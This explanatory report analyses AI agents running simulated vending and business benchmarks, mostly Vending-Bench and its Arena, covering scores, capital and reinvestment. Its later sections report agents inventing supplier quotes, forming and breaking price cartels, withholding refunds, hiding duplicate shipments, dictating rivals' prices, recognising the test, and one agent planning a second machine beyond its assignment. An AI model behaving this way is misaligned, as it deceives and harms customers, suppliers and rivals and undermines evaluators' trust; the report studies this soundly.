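Progress within individual companies has been less steady. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), xAI's models improved from $35 for Grok 4.3, which lost nearly all its money, to $10,537 for Grok 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, about 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's newer models did worse than its earlier ones. Opus 5.5 made $9,235, almost $2,000 less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 made only $5,422.

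Fable 5.2 followed in November and came twelfth, with $9,628. TecAdmin describes it as Anthropic's new top model, ahead of Opus 5.5 on almost everything the company tested, but it earned only about $400 more than Opus 5.5 in the vending business.

The balances also leave out the fees paid to the model's provider, which for a simulated year come to $810 with GPT-6 Astra, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. If the business had to pay those fees, Astra's lead over Sol would shrink from $1,087 to $381.

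### How much five runs can settle

The July result for Opus 5 was a new record, as Inc. Russia reported, beating Opus 4.7 by $245. That gap is well within the spreads for the two models, $2,094 for Opus 5 and $1,181 for Opus 4.7, whether those figures measure variation between runs or uncertainty in the average. If they are standard deviations across runs, Andon Labs would need nearly 400 runs of each model to be reasonably sure that a difference of that size was real.

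Gemini 4 Carbon leads GPT-6 Astra by $970, which is less than Astra's own spread, so it is safer to treat the two as tied. Astra's $4,333 lead over Opus 5 is much more reliable. It is about four times the standard error of that difference if the spreads are standard deviations, but less than twice if they are already standard errors. Andon Labs ran its September models six times each instead of the usual five, which hardly changes these comparisons.

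An average also doesn't show how much an agent's results vary between runs. Suppose one agent finishes all five runs with $8,000, while another finishes four with $9,900 and the fifth with $400. Both average $8,000. Andon Labs' leaderboard has an option to rank by the geometric mean, the fifth root of the five balances multiplied together, which would give the first agent $8,000 and the second about $5,210. If any run ended at zero, the score would be zero. Ranking by the geometric mean gives the same order as ranking by the average logarithm of final wealth, so it penalises ruin much as Kelly's criterion does.

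### Prices, steadiness and trust

Andon Labs finds that the best models in Vending-Bench 2 tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and to buy products cheaply, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers.

In the first version of Vending-Bench, all the agents did much less per day after about day 120, and o3-mini spent long stretches only waiting for the next morning while the daily fee reduced its net worth. This drop in activity can be a result of failure as well as a cause, because an agent with an empty storeroom and no supplier has less to do.

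The effect of supplier prices is easier to work out. This example uses the invented soda from the demand model on an ordinary day and ignores the adjustment for variety. If a can costs the agent $1.00, its best price is about $2.17, at which it sells 5.25 cans and makes $6.13. If the can costs $1.40, the best price rises to about $2.37, sales fall to 4.35 cans and the profit falls to $4.21. Paying 40% more per can therefore cuts the agent's profit by 31%, even when it sets the best price. If it left its price at $2.17, it would make slightly less.

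OpenAI's GPT-5.1 paid its suppliers far too much, buying soda at $2.40 a can and energy drinks at $6. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda by the sixth day of one of its runs. Andon Labs, quoted in Futurism, blamed GPT-5.1's "too much trust in its environment and its suppliers". GPT-5.1 also once paid a supplier before receiving the details of its order, and the supplier turned out to have closed. Some newer models instead bargain with suppliers by citing competing quotes that they made up.

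Fable 5.2 had the opposite problem. Its text showed that it recognised the test and remembered from the published paper that every product had an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. When a supplier closed, it suspected a set-up, and it treated customers' complaints as part of the test. As 新智元 points out, it was partly right, since Andon Labs' description of the benchmark mentions dishonest suppliers, closures and refund demands.

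The model did poorly despite knowing all this. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, paid about 40% more than it needed to for the same goods, and had trouble keeping track of things. Andon Labs thinks the model's reluctance to take risks explains only part of the poor result. The model's score reflects some mix of its guesses about the examiners and its skill at running a shop. The same could be true of other models that have read about the benchmark but don't mention it.

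Small orders are sometimes the right choice. Suppose a reliable supplier charges $400 for a batch of stock, and a new one charges $340 but has a 10% chance of taking the payment and delivering nothing. On average, the new supplier saves the agent $20. An agent with $500 that is maximizing expected log growth should still refuse, because losing $340 would leave it with only $160 to restock and pay the fee. With $5,000, it should accept. An agent that is equally careful all year will be right in the first weeks but will then overpay for stock during most of the remaining months.

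## Do higher Vending-Bench scores come from reinvestment?

Higher Vending-Bench scores mostly don't come from reinvestment, because a single vending machine soon has all the capital it can use. In Andon Labs' later results for the first Vending-Bench, xAI's Grok 4 sold 4,569 items over about 324 selling days, or 14 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, sold about 15 a day. Grok 4 sold nearly three times as many items in total because it kept selling for about three times as long.

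### How much capital the machine can use

Suppose each item costs $1.50 wholesale. At 14 sales a day, two weeks of stock costs about $300, less than the $500 that every agent starts with. Suppose also that the simulation had the same space limits as the real shop in Anthropic's office, where the prompt allowed about 10 items per slot and about 30 of each product in storage. With a different product in each of its twelve slots, the simulated machine would hold 120 items and its storeroom another 360. Filling all that space would cost $720, and a shop that started with $500 and earned $30 a day could earn the other $220 in about a week.

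Capital does limit sales when an agent is nearly broke. With $50 left, it can buy only 33 items, which will last less than three days. It can then increase its sales by reinvesting its profits, but only until the machine is well stocked. Backlund and Petersson's experiment with starting balances is consistent with this. GPT-4o mini sold far less with $100 than with $500, but raising the balance to $2,500 increased sales only slightly. The evidence is weak, though, because three of the model's five standard runs failed early for other reasons.

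An agent with thousands of dollars could keep reinvesting if it found more expensive goods to sell. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* gives the example of $500 tungsten cubes. If the cubes cost $250 wholesale, filling the machine's 120 places would cost $30,000, but this would work only if the simulated customers bought them. The agent could also start a second line of business, as Opus 5 did when it sold goods wholesale to its rivals in the competitive version of the test.

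### What the $63,000 estimate assumes

Andon Labs' estimate of what a good strategy could earn doesn't depend on reinvestment either. The company assumes a profit of $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000. In the benchmark's summary, the imagined player studies 60 days of sales, chooses the most profitable products, such as family-size Doritos, and bargains suppliers down to half price. Daily profit then stays at $206 through the last day, when the player has some $60,000 in the bank.

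Epoch AI treats this figure as skilled human performance, but it is a calculation rather than a person's score. It also assumes many more sales or much more expensive goods, because at 14 sales a day, a daily profit of $206 would require a profit of almost $15 per item. If a bag of Doritos costs the player $2.50 and brings a profit of $5, the machine would have to sell about 41 bags a day. Two weeks of stock would cost about $1,440, which is only a week's profit, so even this shop would soon have more cash than it could use.

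Opus 5's July record of $11,182 works out to a gain of $29 a day, about a seventh of $206. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the record came from a contest between several machines, but the Japanese site TechFeed reports that Opus 5 averaged $11,181.87 on its own and made about $7,000 in a contest with two rivals.

A comparison of two Anthropic models suggests that differences in score come from how well a model buys stock and keeps its machine filled. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, though both started with $500. Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and it kept its machine stocked, while Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty. Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers.

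Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much text it writes before acting. At the maximum setting it wrote about five times as much, so the harness had to compress its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects the model forgot more as a result. If so, the lower setting raised the score by helping the model remember more, without any change in how it invested.

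### Straight line or curve?

A record of the balance through the year would help distinguish steady income from compounding. The table shows two ways to get from $500 to $11,182, one by adding the same amount every day and the other by growing 0.85% a day.

| Time | Steady income | Steady compounding |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start | $500 | $500 |
| Three months | $3,170 | $1,090 |
| Six months | $5,840 | $2,360 |
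| Nine months | $8,510 | $5,140 |
| End of year | $11,182 | $11,182 |

The compounding business makes more than half its profit in the last three months of the year, while the steady one makes a quarter of its profit then. If nothing else changed, a single mid-year balance would be enough to tell them apart.

A short burst of compounding would be harder to see. A shop that grew by 3% a day for 23 days and then earned a constant $29.81 a day would also finish with $11,182. At mid-year it would have about $5,740, only $100 less than the shop with a steady income from the start. Someone would have to look at the first few weeks to find early reinvestment.

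A late rise in the balance can also have other causes, such as a busy season, so an observer would need to know whether the agent first invested more money and then earned more because of it. Examining each run separately is also safer, since runs that fail partway through the year flatten the average.

The published growth curves don't look like sustained compounding. In Backlund and Petersson's original test, o3-mini's average net worth rose at first, then levelled off and dropped around day 150.

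*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test because its simulation is larger. Each agent managed 20 vending machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan for 180 days, and was scored on net assets, meaning cash plus unexpired stock at cost. Five models completed 15 runs in total, and the agent ended every run with more than it started with. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did best, with an average of 309,350 yuan.

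Between days 16–45 and days 136–165, the average daily gain in assets fell for all five models, and it fell in 13 of the 15 runs. If GPT-6.1 Sol had compounded at a steady rate, its daily gain would have almost quadrupled between those periods. Shi and colleagues caution that demand and stock levels also changed, so the fall doesn't prove that the agents managed their businesses worse, but it is strong evidence against sustained compounding.

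AutoVend also has a capacity limit. Its 20 machines hold 200 items each, or 4,000 in total, so the starting money comes to 10 yuan per item of capacity. The simulator is calibrated so that a fully stocked machine sells about 42% more than a typical one. An agent can get that increase by spending more on stock, but it can't buy more machines.

### Unsold stock in the best early run

Backlund and Petersson found that during Sonnet's most profitable run in the first Vending-Bench, its stock grew while its cash stayed low. This looks like reinvestment, but they read it as partly mismanagement, because when the machine ran low, the agent often ordered more products instead of using what it already had in storage.

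The well-reasoned order for 60 cans of Red Bull came from this run. In the same email, the agent said it was changing the order because of "current financial constraints". Its count of 46 remaining cans may have covered only those in the machine, since it generally based orders on the machine's stock. So it may have been short of money for new stock because it had overspent on old stock.

The amounts held in goods and uncollected cash were large for such a small business. Sonnet's three profitable runs averaged about $3,370 in net worth, so the best run must have reached at least that much. That run ended with no more than $500 in cash, so at least $2,870 was in goods and uncollected cash. If all of that was stock at $1.50 an item, it would have lasted about four months at Sonnet's usual rate of sales.

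This problem doesn't show up in net worth, which counts unsold stock at its wholesale price. Vending-Bench 2 scores the final balance instead, and by that rule Sonnet's best run would have scored no more than its starting money.

The same is true of most of the other successful runs. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, seven ended with a higher net worth than they started with, but only one ended with more than $500 in cash. If Backlund and Petersson had scored final cash balances, six of the seven profitable runs would have counted as failures to make money. However, the agents might have sold more of their stock if they had known they would be scored on cash.

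Over-ordering also appears in AutoVend. In one run, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times between days 136 and 169. Some of the products hadn't sold at all during that period. The agent ordered another 80 units of one of them when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse, which cost about 65 yuan a day to store. Shi and colleagues present this as an example and don't claim it was common.

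AutoVend's scoring gives agents little reason to stop such orders near the end. Products last 30 or 90 days after they reach the warehouse, so stock ordered on day 169 still counts at full cost on day 180. The agent loses only the storage fee, unless older goods expire before it can sell them.

### Idle cash and the end of the year

A successful agent in Vending-Bench 2 will have a lot of cash that the business can't use. If $720 fills the machine and storeroom, an agent with $11,182 has more than $10,000 with no obvious use. Holding that money is neither a mistake nor evidence of caution.

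An agent with idle money can spend it on bad investments. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid over $9,000 for a supplier's "membership", which Andon Labs lists as one of the scams the agent fell for. The agent may have expected cheaper goods. But at 14 items a day and $1.50 each, a year's stock costs about $7,700, so the membership wouldn't have paid for itself in that year even if the goods had been free.

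Other agents hold cash when they could use it. In AutoVend, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the highest gross profit per yuan of stock, 5.9% a day, yet finished with a third of GPT-6.1 Sol's assets. Counted across all 20 sites, its machines were completely empty on about a quarter of the days, even though it had suitable goods in the warehouse. GPT-6.1 Sol's shelves were 89% full on average, and Sonnet's were 32% full. Sonnet could have earned more just by moving goods it had already bought into its machines.

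*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi and Pudasaini, 2026) directly tested what agents do with extra capital. In its simulation of a tourist district in Nepal, 100 agents earned wages, ran businesses and set prices. Twenty of them, chosen at random, each received 5,000 rupees, and after 311 time steps they still held 96.7% of that money. This suggests that agents may leave money unused by default, but the result may not apply to a vending business, and it doesn't show whether these agents had good investments available.

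It is hard to tell from final scores whether agents sell down their stock before the year ends, because an agent that finished with two weeks of unsold goods would lose only about $300, less than 3% of Opus 5's average score. Opus 4.8 kept notes with names such as "endgame_plan", so it apparently thought about the deadline. But its machine was often nearly empty anyway, so an empty machine in December could be the result of either planning or neglect. To tell which, someone would have to compare its orders in the last weeks with those earlier in the year.

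### Businesses with more room to grow

Some newer tests give agents more ways to use their earnings. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), an agent starts with 100,000 yuan and can run up to four online stores. In *MerchantBench* (2026), it runs a single store, starting with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit. Three people with no e-commerce experience finished that test with average net assets of 217,610 yuan, about 73 times the starting sum. The best combination of model and harness reached 27.3% of that average, about 20 times the starting sum.

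Even that growth may not have come from expanding the store. MerchantBench starts with room for 50 active product listings, and the human players kept an average of 49.1 active over the year, so they must have filled the available places almost immediately. Their later gains could have come from better products, higher prices or larger orders, and only larger orders clearly require more capital. The agents, by contrast, sometimes gradually stopped acting.

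*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) offers a clearer opportunity for reinvestment. Agents run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. They can spend money on advertising, research and product development, though the returns may take weeks to arrive. The score is the final cash balance. Chen and colleagues loosely estimate that the best possible result is around $2.2 billion, so current agents are unlikely to be limited by a lack of room to grow.

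Claude Fable 5's best CEO-Bench run shows what investing first can look like. Its cash fell from $1 million to $626,000, then rose to $12.6 million. In the Vending-Bench 2 run that Chen and colleagues compare it with, the same model went from $500 to about $5,700. An early fall in cash doesn't prove that an investment is sound, though. Most models in CEO-Bench spent money and never earned it back, and only three of the 16 finished any run above $1 million.

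GPT-5.6 Sol started each run with $1 million. One run ended with $11.3 million, and two went bankrupt around day 190. The three runs average about $3.8 million, but their average log growth is minus infinity because each bankruptcy left the model with nothing. Chen and colleagues rank models by their best run, which favours models that risk bankruptcy for a large gain.

Other agents became cautious too soon. Opus 4.8 explored many strategies early on, then grew more passive once it had a cash reserve, and had no customers left by the middle of its best run. Opus 4.7 began cutting costs and protecting its cash even earlier, and its best run ended with $70,620. A fixed set of rules that used no language model finished with $15.8 million, more than any agent. But Chen and colleagues had tried many versions of those rules and reported the best, while each model had only three attempts.

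CEO-Bench also has better evidence of agents preparing for the end of a run. On day 469, Fable 5 wrote a forecast in which weekly operations spending fell from $35,000 to $7,000 over the final five weeks, which makes sense when only the final cash counts. The company had $12.59 million by then and gained only about $43,000 more. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol let its customer base shrink to zero by day 420. That was probably too early if it could still have found customers who would pay back the cost of acquiring them within 80 days.

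## What do agents do for more money when rivals share the market?

An agent running the only vending machine in a simulation can raise its income only by buying, pricing and stocking better. When other agents sell at the same spot, it can also try to influence what they charge and where they buy. In Vending-Bench Arena, Andon Labs' version of the simulation with competing agents, agents have fixed prices together, broken those agreements and tried to make rivals depend on them for stock. The agents that used these tactics most were not usually the top earners.

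### Several machines at one location

Andon Labs gives each agent in the Arena its own machine and puts all the machines at the same location. The agents may trade and cooperate, but each gets its own score. In the July 2026 games, according to Inc. Russia, that location was a busy tourist street in San Francisco. The agents wrote to each other under human names and knew that their rivals were AI systems, but not which models. They could also report a rival to the management, which never acted on any report. Every report got the same automatic reply, which TechRepublic quotes: "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon."

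Customers in the Arena almost always buy the cheapest option, so a small price cut can take most of a rival's sales. In the September 2026 results from Andon Labs, the same three models ran machines both against each other and alone, which gives a rough idea of how much money competition costs them.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
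| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

Together, the three Arena machines finished with about $26,500, far more than any model made alone, so the agents were not just dividing one machine's customers. The averages come from only four games, and the $164 gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is too small to mean much.

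Claude Opus 5 finished the July Arena games with about $7,000. Its single-player average was $11,182, which some press reports mistakenly give as its Arena result.

An agent's best strategy in the Arena depends on whether it wants a high balance or first place. TechRepublic says the agents' mission was to make more money than the other models, while Andon Labs scores each balance separately. A price agreement that adds $1,000 to every balance raises each agent's score but doesn't change the ranking. An agent that only wants to win would do better to join the agreement and then undercut the agreed price.

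### Price agreements, kept and broken

Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel with its three rivals in the game, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, according to the website Claude World. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the agent congratulated itself on its coordination. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, then denied it had done so several simulated months later.

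Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than the Claude models before it. In one case that Andon Labs describes, it considered whether it could be reported for collusion, decided that the rules didn't forbid colluding, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It often threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price. When it turned down a cartel, the reason seemed to be the risk of punishment. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on the ground that integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

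*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model that ever proposed fixing prices in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In Andon Labs' separate internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This suggests that Fable 5 is more prone to collude, but if the two models were equally prone, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a tenth of the time.

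Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. Andon Labs checked whether this explained the difference and found that Fable 5 still sent more than twice as many messages about coordinating prices per email. In total, it therefore sent at least about twelve times as many of these messages.

In one run, Fable 5 first ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". The summary site NeuronFeed describes another case in which the model publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. That plan doesn't by itself show collusion, because shops often match each other's prices without any agreement.

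In July, Opus 5 played six games against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and proposed or joined a cartel in all six. But the first proposal that Inc. Russia describes came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggested that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle. The wholesale price was $1.50. After the others agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

A one-cent price cut can be worth a lot. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day in total, always from the cheapest machine, and split evenly when prices are equal.

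| Prices | Sol's daily profit | Each rival's daily profit |
|---|---:|---:|
| All three charge $2.15 | $6.50 | $6.50 |
| Sol charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $19.20 | $0 |
| All three charge $2.14 | $6.40 | $6.40 |
| All three charge $1.60 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gains $12.70 on the first day by breaking the price agreement. If the others only match its price, it loses just ten cents a day afterwards, so cheating stays profitable for months. If they start a price war that ends at $1.60, it loses that gain in less than three days. In the actual game, Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it set its price at $2.14 the next day. Sol then complained to the management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

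Over the six games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 once abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week, while Kimi K3 faced low prices from both competitors. Opus 5 also planned to break some of its promises by cutting the price of its most profitable products.

These counts don't easily rank the agents by good conduct. An agent that makes more agreements has more chances to break one, so a fair comparison needs the number each agent made. Breaking a price agreement also usually helps customers, who pay less. Opus 5 broke eleven truces, so rivals couldn't rely on its word, but customers in the simulation would have been worse off if it had kept them.

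Collusion disappeared in the September games. Opus 5.5 considered it about thirty times and rejected it every time, and GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude either.

### Refunds and false quotes

Withholding a refund adds the price of one item to the balance, once. Opus 4.6 told customers it would pay refunds and didn't. In its review of the year, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and said this had saved hundreds of dollars, Claude World reports. When Andon Labs compared Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.5, both received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. Opus 4.7 paid none and GPT-5.5 paid them all.

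Opus 5 didn't make false promises to customers, but it mostly ignored their messages. It paid $8.54 in refunds across its six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that skipping the refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. If both models received similar complaints, paying fewer refunds saved Opus 5 about $108 a game, or 1.5% of what it finished with. Refunds are a good test of how an agent treats customers, but they can't explain much of a difference in scores.

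Lying to suppliers can be worth more, and agents do it in single-player runs as well. Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it was also buying from others. The supplier cut its price by 40%, but the agent placed only one more order there, so the discount may have saved it little.

Claude Opus 5.5 gained more from the same trick. On the sixth day of one run, when it was paying $1.35 for a soda, it told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a price it had just asked for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the invented price. If the agent then bought five sodas a day at $1.00 until the end of the year, it would save about $630, or nearly 7% of its average final balance.

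In another run, Opus 5.5 took the prices it had paid one supplier, reduced each by about 21%, and told another supplier it had paid those lower prices for months. It had dealt with the first supplier for about three weeks.

Agents often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's context at the time or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. The model also kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, so that it would do so whenever a supplier made that mistake.

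### Supplying a rival

These lies give the agent no lasting power over suppliers or customers, because a supplier can raise its price on the next order and a customer can buy elsewhere. Some agents also tried to control a rival's prices or its choice of supplier, which could bring in money for as long as the control lasted.

Opus 4.6 sold KitKats and Snickers to desperate competitors at a large markup. This was exploitative, but it gained only from the sale itself. Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

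Opus 5 went into wholesaling without anyone telling it to. It offered rivals a discount on bulk goods only if they kept their retail prices where it wanted them, and threatened a price war if they refused.

The price condition matters because a competitor could otherwise use the cheaper stock to lower its retail price. Suppose Opus 5 and a rival each sell ten bottles a day, and Opus 5 makes 20 cents on every bottle it supplies to the rival, or $2 a day. If the rival lowers its price and Opus 5 has to cut its own by 20 cents to keep up, Opus 5 loses the same $2. With the condition, it keeps both the wholesale profit and its retail margin.

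Wholesaling is also one of the few ways an agent in this test can invest spare cash. If filling one machine and its storeroom takes about $720, as estimated earlier, an agent supplying two rivals could invest perhaps another $1,440. This counts as reinvestment here because more capital earns more income, though it also soon reaches a limit.

Opus 5 also planned to install a second machine, which would have doubled the space it could fill, although its assignment was to run one. This is the clearest example in Vending-Bench of an agent seeking more capacity after running out of room, but Inc. Russia reports only the plan, not any income from it.

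In one case, Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer and wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The plan would work best on a rival that was short of cash and couldn't wait for a delivery from elsewhere, because a rival with money could email another wholesaler and wait a few days. Fable 5 finished behind both its opponents in the Arena games, so if it carried out the plan, the income wasn't enough to put it ahead.

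These moves deserve separate attention from unpaid refunds, even when they bring in less money, because an agent that sets up a conditional discount gives up some profit now for influence over prices later. That is closer to what an investor does than withholding refunds, which follows a simple rule about costs. The agent is still acting under a prompt that tells it to maximise its balance.

### Did misconduct pay?

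The order in which the models finished gives little reason to think that the worst behaviour brought the most money.

| Arena games | Result | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 earned more | GPT-5.5 paid all refunds and quoted real prices; Opus 4.7 did neither |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices but was more honest than Opus 4.7 |
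| June 2026 | Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Only Fable 5 proposed price fixing |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol won | Sol paid more refunds and broke fewer agreements than Opus 5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol won three of four games | All three models lied to suppliers; none colluded |

GPT-5.5's win shows that an agent could beat a dishonest rival while paying every refund. But Andon Labs also noted that GPT-5.5 took some part in price cartels, though it refused every invitation in the June games. GPT-5.6 Sol's July win is weaker evidence that an honest agent can come out ahead, because the agent also proposed a price floor and immediately undercut it.

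An OpenAI model came first in three of the five comparisons. In the other two, GPT-5.5 finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in May and ahead of Fable 5 in June. The OpenAI models may simply be better at running a shop. GPT-6 Sol earned far more than Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 when each ran a machine alone, so its win in the Arena is weak evidence about the effect of anyone's conduct. The results show that an agent can win without cheating, but not whether Opus 4.7 or Opus 5 would have earned more or less by behaving better.

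Rankings are particularly bad at showing whether cartels are profitable. If an agreement raises every member's profit by the same amount, their order doesn't change. Measuring the gain would require comparing the same models' balances in games with and without a cartel.

Opus 4.8 is the main evidence for a trade-off in the other direction. Andon Labs titled its report on the model "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", where alignment means roughly how well a model's behaviour fits what people want. Andon Labs found none of the lying or attempts to gain power over others that it had seen in Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.8 earned much less.

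Most of the reported reasons, however, have nothing to do with honesty and would have made an unscrupulous agent lose money too. The model fell for scams and left its machine half empty. In the Arena, it priced Coke well above its competitors' and refused to lower the price when sales stopped, defending this as "premium positioning". It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run.

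Opus 4.7 invented competing quotes when bargaining and bought at about half Opus 4.8's prices. Some of that difference may well have come from lying. But GPT-6 Astra had the highest single-player score on the September leaderboard and, according to Andon Labs, never lied, so a capable agent evidently doesn't need false quotes to buy well.

The results for Opus 5.5 are another reason for doubt. It stopped colluding, and it scored lower than Opus 5 in the single-player test. Giving up collusion can't have caused the lower score, because an agent running alone has nobody to collude with. In the Arena, Opus 5.5 finished with about $1,000 more than Opus 5 had, though against different opponents.

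A better experiment would run the same model against the same rivals twice, once with the usual prompt and once with an added rule against lying, price fixing and withholding refunds. The difference between the two balances would be a fair estimate of how much money the misconduct made. TechRepublic mentions that in another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a plain instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. This suggests the added rule would change how agents behave, but it doesn't show how their profits would change.

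### Is this just hard bargaining?

Some readers of Andon Labs' reports thought the behaviour was unremarkable, because the prompt tells the agent to do whatever it takes and people often bluff in negotiations. A model that plays Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, has to deceive the other players to play well. On this view, an agent that lies in Vending-Bench has understood what kind of game it is playing.

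The objection holds for some of the conduct. Asking for a discount is normal, as Andon Labs itself says, and so is undercutting a competitor. But inventing a price history is not normal, and price fixing between competitors is illegal in the United States. Opus 5 noted at one point that it might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against price fixing, but later proposed price floors and dividing products between the agents.

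Diplomacy is also a poor comparison, as other readers replied, because its players have all agreed to be deceived, while the Vending-Bench prompt doesn't say that lying is part of the game. Many people would pay a refund they owed even in a simulation that scored them only on money. An employee whose boss said "do whatever it takes" might reasonably ask whether that included fraud. GPT-5.5 paid its refunds and still earned more than Opus 4.7.

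A stronger objection is that nobody was harmed, since the customers and suppliers were software and the models often knew it. According to Inc. Russia, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs answers that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has yet established that current models can. Andon Labs also concedes that its tests offer individual observations more than a firm basis for comparing how trustworthy different models are.

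Fable 5 was willing to lie and fix prices, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids easily detected misconduct more than seriously harmful misconduct. A simpler explanation is that bluffing is common in the business writing that models learn from, while people usually describe insurance fraud as a crime. The Arena results fit either explanation.

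Some of these models looked better in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had trained by nearly every available measure. According to TechFeed, when Anthropic released Opus 5, it said the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models and gave it an overall misbehaviour score of 2.3, better than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5. Five days after the release, Andon Labs published its account of the broken truces and invented quotes.

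Both findings could be accurate. An average over many kinds of test can improve while behaviour in one of them gets worse, and few tests have a model compete for a whole year with its score tied to its bank balance. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 5 in Anthropic's comparison, but Andon Labs found many lies to suppliers in Opus 5's runs and none in Opus 4.8's.

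## What did Project Vend show about spending real money?

The agent in Project Vend lost money at first because it sold things too cheaply to anyone who asked. Employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office soon learned that haggling worked, whereas customers in Vending-Bench, the earlier simulation, don't haggle. A later version of the shop, with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, had few losing weeks, but the people running the experiment decided to open new sites, rather than the agent.

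### A shop in the office

Anthropic nicknamed the first agent Claudius and ran it on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic prompted it to make a profit without letting its balance fall below zero, and told it that it could sell more than the usual office snacks. Anthropic also gave it tools for keeping notes because the shop's full history was too long for its context.

The agent's customers tried to take advantage of it, but it didn't face swindling suppliers like those in Vending-Bench 2, because Andon Labs posed as the wholesaler.

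### Selling below cost

Anthropic's graph shows that the shop's net worth fell most steeply when the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes. An employee had jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others then wanted one too. The agent quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost, and sold them for less than it paid.

The agent set the price of the cubes too low to make money on an order of any size, though a smaller order would have lost less. Buyers had already asked for the cubes, so the loss didn't come from a failed gamble on demand. The usual advice about how much to stake doesn't help an agent that hasn't checked whether the deal is profitable.

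Smaller price cuts also greatly affect a shop that relies on its own earnings. The table uses an invented product that costs $2.00 wholesale and normally sells for $3.00. It assumes the shop sells everything it buys and spends all the proceeds on more stock.

| Selling price | Profit per item | $100 of stock brings in | Rounds of stock needed to double the money |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $3.00 | $1.00 | $150.00 | 2 |
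| $2.25 (25% off) | $0.25 | $112.50 | 6 |
| $1.80 (40% off) | −$0.20 | $90.00 | never |

A 25% discount takes away three-quarters of the profit. At 40% off, the shop loses money every round, and reinvesting everything makes it lose money faster.

Claudius offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. One of them pointed out that they made up about 99% of its customers, so the discount was a price cut for nearly everyone. The agent agreed and said it would stop issuing discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Customers also talked it into lowering prices it had already quoted, and it gave away goods including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

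The agent also missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Six cans cost $15 online in the United States, so the agent could have made $85, as much as the profit on 85 of the $3.00 items in the table. The sale would have needed only $15 of capital and no shelf space, but the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind.

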